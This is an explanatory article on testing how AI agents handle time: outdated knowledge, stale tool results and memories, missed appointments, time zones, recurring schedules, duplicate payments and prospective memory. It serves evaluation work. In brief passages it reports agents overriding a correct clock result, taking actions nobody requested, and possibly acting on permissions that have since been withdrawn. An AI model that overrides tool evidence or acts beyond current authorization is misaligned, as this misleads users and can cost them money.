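| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 | 10.8 | 53.1 | 42.1 |
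| Phi-4 | 47.8 | 10.0 | 51.0 | 42.7 |

An outdated paragraph lowered scores on questions about the present by 8 to 16 percentage points. Newer paragraphs lowered scores on questions about the past even more, especially for Phi-4 and the smaller Llama model. Some errors made without a paragraph were probably unavoidable. For example, Pęzik and colleagues found that GPT-4o's knowledge dropped off in October 2023, more than a year before the benchmark's present.

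Dates in the text helped the models detect a mismatch. Removing them from the newer paragraphs lowered GPT-4o's score from 57.3% to 45.9% and raised the share of answers taken from the misleading text from 14.6% to 39.6%. A search tool that returns text without its publication date makes this mistake more likely.

Another task asks about a date in 2050, where the right answer is "Unknown". GPT-4o gave that answer 99.4% of the time and Llama 3 8B only 2.0%. Answering "Unknown" to questions about the future is useful only if the model has the right current date. A model that assumes it is 2024 could wrongly give the same answer about 2026, because it would treat that year as the future too.

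GPT-4o's published average of 79.36 on the benchmark leaves out the hardest task, which combines date arithmetic with recall. Including it lowers the average to 75.9. Llama 3.1 70B's overall average is 72.47, but the abstract presents this figure as the model's score on the misleading paragraphs.

Real cases can be harder to score than questions about presidents. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers required action, it relied on American standards with higher thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in 2024. The answer may reflect the wrong place instead of the wrong date, since a European limit does not replace an American one, though the researchers present it as outdated knowledge. A test question should name the country so that the two errors can be told apart.

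### When do leap seconds end?

The October 2026 decision to end leap seconds makes a good test because several years of articles give the earlier answer, 2035. A clear wording is "From what date will timekeepers stop adding leap seconds to UTC?" As of December 2026, the reference answer is 20 May 2027.

The scoring rule has to cover answers containing the phrase "by 2035". The phrase is still literally true, because the 2022 decision set the change for 2035 or earlier, but it doesn't help someone planning a software update for 2027. The scorer can count any answer based on 2035 as outdated unless it also includes the new date.

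The tester asks the question under three conditions:

- without search
- with search results from both 2022 and October 2026
- with search results from 2022 only

For the second condition, the current pages could include the Chinese report of the vote by the news agency Xinhua, which gives the full date, and Euronews' *World time to drop the leap second from May 2027* (2026), which has the month in its headline. The order of the results should vary between runs. Otherwise, an agent that always trusts the first result will look careful or careless depending only on which page is listed first.

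Each reply gets three separate scores.

| Reply | Answer | Stated uncertainty | Decision to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In 2035", with search available but unused | Outdated | None | Did not check |
| "By 2035, but this may have changed since my training", without search | Outdated | Appropriate | Could not check |
| The same words, with search available but unused | Outdated | Appropriate | Did not check |
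| "In 2035", after opening only a page from 2022 | Outdated | None | Checked, but missed the page's age |
| "On 20 May 2027", after opening a page from October 2026 | Current | None needed | Checked |

Suppose an agent with search wrongly answers 2035 in 12 of 20 runs, and in 9 of those 12 it warns that the information may be old but does not search. Its accuracy is 40%, but the other two scores show that it usually recognized the risk and failed to act on it, so an instruction to search might correct most of the errors. An agent that gave 12 wrong answers without any warning would have the same accuracy but would have shown no sign of recognizing the risk.

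The agent cannot find the right answer if it has only the 2022 pages. In a good reply, it gives the 2022 decision, states how old the source is and says that the plan may have changed.

The tester should also ask about a fact that cannot change, such as the year leap seconds began (1972). If the agent searches as often for such facts as for ones that may have changed, it is not distinguishing between them. Extra searches take time and cost money, but they are a smaller fault than confidently giving a wrong date.

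Some models may give the new date without having any information about the vote, because BIPM (2026) published the date in the draft resolution before the vote. Asking who made the decision and when can show whether a model has information about the result or only about the proposal. The tester can also set the controlled clock to 1 September 2026 and remove all pages published after that date. The correct answer is then that 2035 is the agreed limit and 20 May 2027 is a proposal.

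As developers train new models on text from after the vote, those models will answer the probe correctly from memory, so it will no longer show whether they check.

### A clock change that no longer happens

A second probe uses Vancouver, where the UTC offset in a current library can differ from the one an older model learned. British Columbia announced in March 2026 that it was moving to permanent Pacific daylight time, according to The Canadian Press' *Clocks from coast to coast to coast* (2026). IANA's *Time Zone Database Release 2026b* (2026) therefore keeps America/Vancouver at −07:00 all year. Under the old rules, the city would have returned to −08:00 on 1 November.

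The question is what 09:00 in Vancouver on 15 January 2027 will be in UTC. The table includes two control questions.

| Local time | Old rules | Release 2026b |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, 15 January 2027, 09:00 | 17:00 UTC | 16:00 UTC |
| Vancouver, 15 July 2027, 09:00 | 16:00 UTC | 16:00 UTC |
| Seattle, 15 January 2027, 09:00 | 17:00 UTC | 17:00 UTC |

The July question has the same answer under both sets of rules, so a tester who asked only about summer couldn't tell which rules the agent was using. Seattle used to keep the same time as Vancouver but still changes its clocks, so an agent that has learned of the Canadian change might wrongly apply it to Seattle.

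An agent can get the wrong answer even with an up-to-date library. If it sends "09:00 in America/Vancouver", the library applies the new rule and returns 16:00 UTC. But if the agent fills in the UTC offset from memory and sends "09:00−08:00", the library returns 17:00 UTC, which is correct for that offset but an hour late for Vancouver. The tool log shows which request the agent made.

The agent may also override a correct tool result. IANA's release labels Vancouver's new time MST (Mountain Standard Time), while the province calls it Pacific daylight time. A model that has learned that Vancouver uses PST in winter might treat MST as an error and wrongly change the answer by an hour. The scorer should compare offsets, accept either name, and record whether the agent looked for an explanation before changing the tool's result.

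Before running the probe, the tester should confirm that the library gives −07:00 for Vancouver in January. It is also best to avoid places where a change is pending. IANA said in its notes for release 2026c that it expected similar changes in Canada's Northwest Territories but that they were not yet formal.

### Comparing three remedies

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
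| Date in the prompt | A wrong assumed year and outdated search queries | Facts that changed after training |
| Clock tool | The same, if the agent calls the tool in time | Facts that changed after training |
| Instruction to check facts that may have changed | Old facts, if the agent can search | The wrong year, if the agent has no date |

**Putting the date in the prompt** is the simplest remedy, and it gives the agent the date from the first step. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this by giving models a system prompt that stated the current year, trying every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo 2 trained with such prompts repeated the supplied year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for a version without that training. Three of the five Qwen 3.5 models repeated it every time. Gemma 3 27B did so in only 29.6% of cases, although the smaller Gemma 3 12B did so in 98.6%.

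The prompt had much less effect on verb tense. In the "In 2019 there" test, the year implied by the specially trained OLMo 2 model's verbs matched the supplied year in only 1.7% of cases, or about six of the 351 years. The implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could match at most 12 of the supplied years, and it matched about half of those. The 1.7% figure makes the problem look worse than it would be in practice, because few real agents will ever need to work as if the year were far outside that range.

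An agent could state the date correctly and still write in December 2026 that an October 2026 vote "will take place". A tester can look for this error by supplying the date, asking for a summary of events before and after it, and checking the verb tenses.

A clock tool gives the date at the moment of the call, but an agent may search with the wrong year before calling it. The model can also reject the result, as Gemini 2.5 did when it said the user's system clock was wrong. Including a date in the prompt may also reduce use of the tool, since agents in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time* seldom called it when the prompt already contained a date.

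**An instruction to check.** An agent given the date or a clock still has to look up the result of the October vote. An instruction can list the kinds of fact to look up, such as laws, prices, officeholders and software versions, and tell the agent to compare each source's date with today's. Xian and colleagues found mixed results, which suggests testing the wording on each model, since an instruction that helps one may harm another.

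Turning each of the three remedies on or off gives eight versions of the agent to compare on the same questions. On the leap-second question, a model trained before October 2026 should still answer 2035 if given only the date. But it should be more likely to include a warning, because it can now estimate how long ago its training data ended. If the agent can search, adding the instruction should also change the answer.

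## Testing whether an agent notices that time has passed

An agent can start a conversation with the right date and still go wrong later, because a pause between messages leaves its context unchanged. When a user returns after a long absence, the agent has to find out how long the user was away and decide which earlier messages, search results and notes it can still rely on. Testers can simulate the absence by moving the controlled clock forward between two messages.

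### When to call a tool again

An agent that looked up a share price three hours ago should look it up again before quoting it, but it can reuse a list of United Nations members it looked up the same afternoon. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tested this decision in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), using a dataset called TicToc. It covers 76 scenarios: 29 in which the information changes slowly, 25 in which it changes occasionally, and 22 in which it changes within minutes or seconds. Each conversation contains earlier tool results and ends with a new question from the user, which the agent can answer from those results or by calling a tool again.

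GPT-4o wrote the conversations from examples the researchers wrote by hand. Another model and people then checked the conversations, and 1,864 passed. Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how much time passes before the final question. The table gives the average gaps.

| How fast the information changes | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | An airline's baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
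| From time to time | Hotel rooms and prices | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Within minutes or seconds | Orders for a share | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each of the 5,592 versions on a four-point scale, from a definite preference for a direct answer to a definite preference for a tool call. The researchers kept only the 3,016 versions with a clear verdict. In 1,112 of these, people wanted a tool call, and in the other 1,904 they wanted a direct answer. Close calls therefore cannot explain a low score. (One sentence of the paper swaps the cut-offs for the two groups, so anyone who reuses the data should check the labels first.)

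### The normalized alignment rate

Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because an agent that never called a tool would match the human verdict in 1,904 of 3,016 cases, or 63%. Cheng and colleagues instead used the normalized alignment rate, which gives the two groups equal weight:

rate = ½ × (share of "call" cases in which the agent calls a tool + share of "answer" cases in which it does not)

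An agent that never calls a tool is right in 0% of the cases where people wanted a call and 100% of the others, so its rate is 50%. An agent that always calls one also scores 50%, as does one that decides at random. If an agent calls a tool in 70% of the cases where people wanted a call and in 40% of the others, it is right in 70% of the first group and 60% of the second, so its rate is (70 + 60) / 2 = 65%.

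Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55%. Adding a timestamp to every message helped some of the larger models, but no model scored above 65%.

For most models, timestamps increased tool calls in both groups but did little to improve the models' judgment of when a call was needed. Stating the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", raised a few models' rates by up to four percentage points and had no effect on most, so subtracting one timestamp from another was probably not the main difficulty.

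Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. They may treat the number of messages as a sign of how old the information is. Testers should therefore vary conversation length and gap length separately. A three-month gap after only two messages would be a useful test case.

The rate counts both kinds of error equally, but one can do more harm than the other. An unnecessary look-up of a share price takes an extra second, while a missed one could lose money. In some of TicToc's conversations, the user repeats a booking request that has already succeeded, so an unnecessary call could book a second room. Testers should report the two error rates separately as well as the average.

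Testers can also use the three gaps to check an agent without human verdicts. The case for calling a tool again normally gets stronger as the gap grows, so an agent that calls it after three minutes but not after three days is inconsistent. Cheng and colleagues used this rule to reject careless annotators, and it can also serve as a property-based test for agents.

### Prompting and further training

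Cheng and colleagues first added a short reminder to the system prompt that time was passing and the environment might change, but it had almost no effect. They then wrote a longer prompt with examples, such as a garden assistant that does not need to measure damp soil again after five minutes but should after four days. This considerably improved the performance of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but most of the other models hardly changed.

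Training worked much better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one that people preferred. They trained five small open models on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26, and all five improved greatly. The models could not have memorized the test scenarios, but the same process produced the training and test conversations, so the gain might be smaller on conversations that someone else wrote.

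Das (2026), in *TIME*, found a similar benefit with a different method and test. Das trained models to reason briefly whenever a timestamp or another cue suggested the situation had changed. The test has 77 short dialogues, some with a long silence. Qwen3-32B scored 37.4 out of 100 with its usual reasoning and 64.8 after the training. Das developed the test alongside the training method and used a single AI judge, so this result also needs checking on independent material.

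The models in TicToc date from 2025 or earlier. A forum post, *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, tests how well newer coding agents, including ones running on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, can tell how long they have been working. With a tool that returned the elapsed time, the agents were nearly always right. Without it, their estimates were only a few percent off, because they searched their transcripts for clues such as file dates and test timings. Estimates got worse when a model saw only a copy of the transcript, and the errors doubled when the researchers removed the times from that copy. Testers who want to see how an agent behaves without a clock therefore have to remove dates from file listings and logs as well as from the prompt.

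### An appointment that has passed

In TicToc, an agent can replace old information by calling a tool. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time*, a study from November 2026, tests a harder case, in which an appointment's date passes and nobody records what happened.

In one example, the conversation begins on 1 March 2026, and the user has a health check at 09:00 on 6 May. The agent's notes contain the booking, instructions for preparing, an unrelated invitation, and an earlier plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow. On 5 June the user returns and asks how to plan the evening, given what the agent already knows. The agent should recognize that the appointment date has passed and that the notes don't show whether the user went.

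The researchers used up to 19 kinds of appointment, including visa interviews and driving tests. They kept the notes and the question fixed and moved a controlled clock, mostly to one day before the appointment, 30 days after it and 120 days after it. They collected 940 responses from five models under five conditions:

- The question gave no date, but the agent could call a clock tool.
- The current date came with the question.
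- The conversation already contained a result from the clock tool.
- A note gave the current date and the appointment date, and stated whether the appointment date had passed.
- The user asked for advice as of a named date.

The models could compare dates when asked to. In a separate test with explicit dates, four of them answered 69 or 70 of 70 questions correctly. The same four called the clock in 93.5% of responses when the question gave no date. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, called it once in 42 responses.

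Even when the agent checked the clock, it often did not update its advice. The study compared 40 pairs of responses, one from the day before an appointment and one from 30 days after it, in which the agent had checked the clock both times. All 40 responses from the day before correctly treated the appointment as upcoming, but 17 of the later responses still treated it as upcoming.

### Noticing the date without acting on it

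Four of the models show their reasoning, so the researchers could check whether these models had noticed the date. The researchers examined 346 responses from after the appointment in which the model had the current date. In 342 of them, the reasoning included the fact that the appointment date had passed. Yet 120 of the 346 answers treated the appointment as upcoming, including 116 where the reasoning had included that fact.

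In the health-check example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash noted in its reasoning that 6 May was a month ago. It then told the user to write down the appointment time, check the clinic's location, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. A later version, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, received the same notes and date but dropped the old plan and asked which upcoming event the user wanted to prepare for.

The table shows results for each model separately. A stale answer is one that treats the past appointment as upcoming. The second column counts the stale answers that a model gave after reasoning that the date had passed. The other columns show how the number of stale answers changed in matched runs when the researchers added information to the question.

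| Model | Noticed, but gave a stale answer | Date added | Clock result added | Note added that the date had passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58 of 87 | 20 → 11 of 23 | 21 → 19 of 25 | 21 → 0 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 53 of 88 | 21 → 15 of 25 | 22 → 13 of 26 | 22 → 0 of 26 |
| hy3 | 5 of 87 | 5 → 1 of 24 | 5 → 0 of 26 | 5 → 0 of 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 84 | 0 → 0 of 20 | 0 → 0 of 21 | 0 → 0 of 21 |
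| qwen3-vl-plus | Reasoning not shown | 25 → 1 of 26 | 25 → 0 of 26 | 25 → 0 of 26 |
| All | 116 of 346 | 71 → 28 of 118 | 73 → 32 of 124 | 73 → 0 of 123 |

Adding the date cut stale answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs, and adding the note cut them from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. The drop in each of the last three columns has *p* < 10⁻⁹ by the McNemar test.

The totals combine different faults. Adding the date to the prompt nearly eliminated the fault in qwen3-vl-plus, which had never checked the clock after the appointment, and this model accounts for 24 of the net drop of 43. DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly always checked the clock unprompted, so giving it the clock's result in advance made little difference. From the totals alone, a developer might expect adding the date to reduce the problem by more than half, but for some models it would barely help.

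The paper concludes from the note's effect that the main difficulty was working out how the two dates were related. But it also found that the reasoning had already worked this out in 342 of 346 responses. The note more likely helped by making the conclusion more prominent. Testers could check this by taking the model's own sentence saying that the date has passed and adding it to the conversation as a note. If the stale answers disappear, the model had the right conclusion but gave it too little weight.

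Whatever the explanation, there is a simple remedy. Ordinary code can compare each stored date with the clock and add a line such as "This appointment was 30 days ago, and its outcome is unknown" before the record reaches the model. This works only for records with a date that software can find, so it would not help with a note such as "The user has a cold".

A longer absence did not reduce the number of stale answers. With the clock result already in the conversation, 18 of 93 answers were stale after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. By contrast, all five models got the date right when the user asked for advice as of a named date. They treated the appointment as upcoming in all 70 cases where the named date was 15 days before it, and in none of the 69 cases where the named date was 30 days after it.

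### Assuming that the appointment took place

An agent that notices the date of a health check has passed can still wrongly assume that the user attended. The notes show only that the user had booked it, and the user may have missed or postponed it. An agent that replies "Now that your check-up is done" is unlikely to offer to rebook it.

When the models were told in the note that the date had passed, 102 of 189 answers (54%) contained words associated with a completed event. The count comes from a word list that also matches cautious phrases such as "if you have already been", so it overstates the error by an unknown amount.

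The study's score for acceptable advice does not fill this gap. To pass, an answer must avoid preparing the user for a past appointment and must offer suitable guidance for the evening. An answer that wrongly assumed the user had attended could do both. The AI judge also rejected six answers because they only asked which event the user meant, although the scoring rules list that question as acceptable guidance. Testers who reuse these rules should add a separate score for unsupported claims about what happened.

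The dialogues are synthetic and in Chinese, and they all end with the same question. The models may have copied the old plan to "rest tonight and try again tomorrow" because it fits a question about tonight so well. Repeating the test without that plan would show how much of the error it causes. When the researchers repeated 48 cases, 13 gave mixed results across runs.

The study shows that a model can notice a date and fail to act on it, but its averages are a poor guide to how often another agent would do so, because the five models it tested varied widely. When the question included no date, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave no stale answers in 21 responses given after the appointment had passed, while qwen3-vl-plus gave 25 in 26. None of the models came from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

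### Memories that new information invalidates

Something the user mentions later can also show that a stored fact is no longer true. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer suggest a commute by bike. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 such scenarios, each placed in a history of mostly unrelated conversations totalling up to 150,000 tokens.

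In half the scenarios, the new information concerns the same fact as the old. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up the utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does. Each scenario comes with three questions, which the researchers asked in separate copies of the conversation so that one could not give away the answer to another:

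- **Recognizing the change:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **Resisting a false premise:** Since the user cycles every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Acting on the change:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two halves. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the project's code page, icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*.

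| System | Recognizing the change | Resisting a false premise | Acting on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.8 | 9.5 | 39.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a special memory system, usually recognized a change when asked about it directly. But it accepted the false premise in most cases, so it offers little protection to a user who has forgotten to mention a change. It recognized 69% of changes in which one fact undermined another, compared with 92% of other changes.

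Some of the failures are debatable. A bike maintenance plan does no harm to someone with a broken leg, who will probably ride again. In another scenario, a user starts out living in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has moved away, but the user could be on holiday. A careful agent might ask whether the user has moved, and the scoring rules should allow for that.

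Retrieving the right information was not enough for memory systems to solve the problem. One system, LightMem, retrieved the new information in 67.8% of the cases that tested acting on it, but its answer was still wrong in 78.6% of the cases where it did so. It had usually kept the old memory beside the new one without marking either as out of date.

Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, compares each new piece of information with the stored memories as it arrives and marks the ones that no longer hold. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognizing changes and resisting false premises. GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem scored only 37.5% on acting, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

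Later work scored higher on the harder half of the benchmark. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the tasks so that an agent rejoins a team after an absence, and added a check of the agent's memories when it returns. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88.8% with the check and 70.3% with the best of the simpler methods. Because the tasks changed, these figures are not comparable with those in the table.

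The problem is much easier when two records openly disagree and both have dates. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) asked models about facts such as an athlete's current team and gave them both old and new records. Qwen2.5 14B answered 55.8% of questions correctly when the records had no dates and 95.9% when they showed the year. Moving the newest record to the top without showing the year lowered its score to 32.9%. Dates alone are not enough when the agent has to infer the conflict, for example that a broken leg affects a cycling plan.

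### Scoring each step separately

To handle a returning user correctly, an agent has to get the current time, infer what has changed and act on that inference. Testers can score each step and then repeat the failed runs, giving the agent more information.

| Step | What the tester records | What to add in a repeat run |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the time | Whether the agent called the clock or already had the date | The current date |
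| Drawing the inference | Whether the reasoning says that the date has passed | A note that the date has passed |
| Acting on it | The advice, and any bookings or calendar changes | Nothing, because this is the result under test |

Suppose an agent is run 100 times after an appointment date. It gets the current time in 95 runs, states that the date has passed in 90 of those, and gives suitable advice in 60 of those 90. If it fails the other 40 runs, its pass rate is 60%. Scoring each step separately shows that 30 of the 40 failures come after the agent has recognized that the date has passed. A better clock tool could prevent at most five failures, because the agent failed to get the time in only five runs.

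When a model's reasoning is hidden, the tester can ask "Has the appointment date passed?" in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking in the original would remind the agent to check. The tester should score the final action even when an earlier step seems to have failed. In STALE, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better at acting on a change than at recognizing it when asked.

The test also needs cases in which the old record is still useful. Otherwise, an agent could pass by ignoring everything from before the user's absence. For the health check on 6 May, a small set would be:

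| Date and records | Question | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May, booking only | How should I plan tonight? | Help the user prepare |
| 5 June, booking only | How should I plan tonight? | Drop the preparations, and don't assume that the user attended |
| 5 June, booking and a message confirming attendance | How should I plan tonight? | Drop the preparations, and treat the check as done |
| 5 June, booking only | When was my health check booked for? | 6 May at 09:00 |

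Without these controls, a test can miss the loss of valid memories. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, emptying the agent's memory on its return removed all the outdated information and all the valid information, yet the agent still scored at least 96% on overall accuracy. *PACMI* (2026) describes a benchmark that guards against missing such a loss by asking about the past as well as the present and by including a related memory that is still valid.

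Scorers have to look for outdated assumptions that the answer doesn't state. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) found that automatic checks of draft answers often missed these in open-ended requests. For example, a weekly plan that allows 20 minutes for the journey to work may still be based on cycling, even if it doesn't mention a bike. Before the test, the tester should list signs of such assumptions for each scenario, such as a route along a cycle path or a travel time too short for the bus.

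Averages across questions can hide failures within a scenario. Xiong and colleagues also counted how often an agent passed all three of STALE's questions for the same scenario. With their check in place, Qwen3.5-122B averaged 52.3% across the questions but passed all three in only 39.0% of scenarios.

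## Testing schedules, reminders and deadlines

Suppose a team meets every Thursday at 09:00 New York time and one member joins from London, normally at 14:00. On 18 March 2027 she has to join at 13:00, because the clocks go forward on 14 March in New York but not until 28 March in London. An agent that sets up this meeting has to save a record that other software can use to work out the right time every week after the agent has finished.

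Britain changes its clocks on the last Sundays of March and October. The daylight saving bill in Congress should not affect the March example. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), if the bill became law during the winter, Americans would put their clocks forward one last time in March and leave them there. The November dates below would then need recalculating.

### What the agent has to store

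The record needs the local time, the time zone and the recurrence rule. In the iCalendar format, which most calendar programs can read, the meeting looks like this:

```
DTSTART;TZID=America/New_York:20270107T090000
RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;BYDAY=TH
```

The table compares this record with one that stores the fixed offset −05:00, New York's offset on the day the series begins.

| Thursday in 2027 | Correct time in New York | Correct time in London | New York time with the fixed offset |
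|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | 09:00 | 14:00 | 09:00 |
| 18 March | 09:00 | 13:00 | 10:00 |
| 25 March | 09:00 | 13:00 | 10:00 |
| 1 April | 09:00 | 14:00 | 10:00 |
| 4 November | 09:00 | 13:00 | 10:00 |
| 11 November | 09:00 | 14:00 | 09:00 |

The fixed offset makes 34 of the year's 52 meetings an hour late, so somebody will notice by the end of March. A less obvious mistake is to store the meeting as 14:00 in Europe/London, perhaps because the London member made the request. That record is wrong on only three Thursdays, 18 March, 25 March and 4 November, so a tester who checked one date in January and one in July would miss the error.

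The scorer should therefore expand the saved rule into separate meetings and compare their instants with the reference answers, including in weeks when only one country has changed its clocks. Having the agent move a single meeting to 10:00 is also a useful test, and the other meetings should keep their original times. CivilTime-Bench does not cover such cases, and *When 1+1 ≠ 2* lists irregular schedules among the things it leaves out.

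### Jobs set for a skipped or repeated hour

Many agents hand timed work to a job scheduler, a program that starts other programs at set times. The best known is cron, which comes with most Unix-like systems. A cron entry beginning `30 2 * * *`, where each asterisk means "every", runs a command at 02:30 every day. According to their documentation, schedulers differ in how they handle New York's missing 02:30 on 14 March 2027 and its two 01:30s on 7 November.

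| Scheduler | Daily job at 02:30, 14 March | Daily job at 01:30, 7 November |
|---|---|---|
| cron on Debian | Runs soon after the clocks change | Runs once |
| Amazon EventBridge Scheduler | Does not run | Runs once |
| Quartz, a Java scheduler | May not run | May run twice |

Debian's special treatment applies only to jobs with a fixed hour and minute. A job set for every half hour follows the new clock time, so it runs the right number of times on both nights when the clocks change. Setting the server to UTC avoids the problem, but a job fixed at 14:00 UTC then moves by an hour in New York twice a year.

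If an agent promises a backup "every night at 02:30", the backup may not run as promised on the nights when daylight saving time starts and ends. To check, the tester runs the controlled clock through both nights and counts the backups instead of reading the saved schedule entry. Moving the clock by hand from 01:59 to 03:00 is a poor substitute because it tests a clock correction instead of a daylight saving change.

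Some agents also manage their own schedules. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent that can create and change its own reminders, appointments and recurring tasks. Its default limits are 20 unsupervised cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour, and when it reaches either one, the scheduler skips jobs until the allowance renews. Testers should use up the allowance just before a reminder is due to see whether it arrives late or not at all.

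### How a repeated run pays twice

When the clocks go back and 01:30 occurs twice, a scheduler that runs a payment job both times may send the landlord the rent twice. The agent may be unable to notice, because each run often starts with an empty context. A duplicate payment can also happen when the first payment succeeds just as the connection fails, so that the agent receives an error and tries again. According to the documentation for Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, a scheduled job can occasionally start twice or not at all, so developers should write jobs that can safely run twice.

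The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that identifies the intended payment. The payment service carries out the first request with a given label and ignores any later ones. The label has to be based on what the payment is for, such as "rent, November 2027", and not on when the run starts. The two runs start an hour apart, so labels based on start times would differ and both payments would go through.

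The opposite mistake is possible with hourly jobs. When the clocks go back, a car park that charges every hour on the half hour should charge at both 01:30s, because a customer who parks all day is there for 25 hours. If the service labelled each charge with only the local date and time, it would discard the second 01:30 charge, which is legitimate, as a duplicate.

A test can have the payment tool complete the transfer and then return a timeout error. The agent passes if the account shows one payment at the end, whether the agent reused the label or checked the account before trying again.

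The tester can also withdraw the user's permission after a payment is set up but before it is due. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between conversations, notes that an action authorized last week may no longer be permitted today. It finds that benchmarks rarely measure whether an agent checks that it still has permission.

### The 31st and 29 February

The instruction "Pay the cleaner on the 31st of every month" has at least three readings. The agent could pay only in the seven months that have a 31st, on the last day of every month, or on the 1st of the next month when there is no 31st. Most people probably want the last day, but software often does something else. Cron and a plain iCalendar rule both skip months without a 31st, so the cleaner would not be paid in April.

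iCalendar can express the last day of the month with `BYMONTHDAY=-1`. An agent that instead adds a month to the previous payment date may introduce drift. From 31 January 2027 it goes to 28 February, then to 28 March and 28 April, and never returns to the end of the month. A test has to look at March or later, because the February payment is correct either way.

Yearly events on 29 February behave the same way. With the plain rule, a reminder for a child born on 29 February 2024 appears only in leap years, such as 2028 and 2032. Adding a year at a time moves it to 28 February in 2025 and leaves it there, even in leap years. For a birthday, the agent can ask the family which day they prefer. For an insurance policy or a visa, the contract or the law sets the date, so the agent should look for the rule before asking the user.

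### "Tomorrow" after midnight and abroad

At 00:20 on Friday 12 March 2027, a user who has not yet gone to bed types "wake me tomorrow at 9". Tomorrow is Saturday by the calendar, but the user almost certainly means 9 that same morning. The same words would be clear at 15:00, so the tester should run the request at both times. Asking for confirmation at 15:00 would annoy the user needlessly, but if the agent silently chooses Saturday in response to the 00:20 request, the user could be late for work.

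If the agent asks before setting an alarm, the user may fall asleep without replying. A cautious agent sets the Friday alarm first and then asks, because losing an hour's sleep to an unwanted alarm is less serious than the flight the user could miss without one.

Reminders can also go wrong when the user travels. When it is 10:00 on Tuesday 12 January 2027 in Tokyo, it is still 20:00 on Monday in New York. If a New Yorker visiting Tokyo then asks for a reminder "tomorrow at 9", she probably means Wednesday morning in Tokyo. An agent that still uses her home time zone will choose 09:00 on Tuesday in New York, and her phone will ring at 23:00 on Tuesday in Tokyo.

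When the user travels, some reminders should move to the new time zone and others should not. A morning alarm should follow the traveller's local time, but a weekly call with the New York office should stay on New York time. A medicine reminder may need to follow the time since the last dose instead. If someone takes a pill at 21:00 in Tokyo and flies home to New York overnight, 21:00 in New York comes only 14 hours after that dose, so an agent that follows the local clock could prompt the next one too early.

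In most of these cases, a confirmation such as "I'll remind you at 09:00 on Wednesday 13 January, Tokyo time" is enough, because it lets the user correct the agent without having to answer a question. When the request contains a relative date, the scorer can require the reply to state the weekday, date and place.

### Acting at the right moment

An agent can record a calendar entry correctly and still forget to act on it. Psychologists call remembering to do something later "prospective memory". One test of it in people is Virtual Week, a board game in which players carry out errands over seven imaginary days. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts the game for agents.

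The simulated week has 80 steps and 81 scored tasks, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opens. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity and decides whether any postponed task is due. The agent's options also include tasks that nobody asked for. The agent cannot see the clock, its email or several other sources of information unless it checks them. During the week, 11 changes cancel, replace or reschedule tasks.

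The score is F1, which CivilTime-Bench also uses for abstentions. Here it combines tasks done on time, actions that were not due and due tasks left undone. If the agent acts outside a task's allowed time, the error counts twice, as a missed task and as an unwanted action. This double penalty is reasonable for a task like catching a train but severe for one like watering the plants.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in several setups. The table gives the average score and the totals for all eight runs.

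| Setup | Average F1 | Actions not due | Checks of hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| Model keeps a to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| Model can turn on regular prompts to check | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
| Automatic prompt every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |
| Coordinator with three helper agents | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 |

The models checked hidden information only 106 times in 640 steps when working alone. The team of agents checked 15 times as often but had the lowest score of the five. Frequent prompts led the models to act more often, including when nothing was due.

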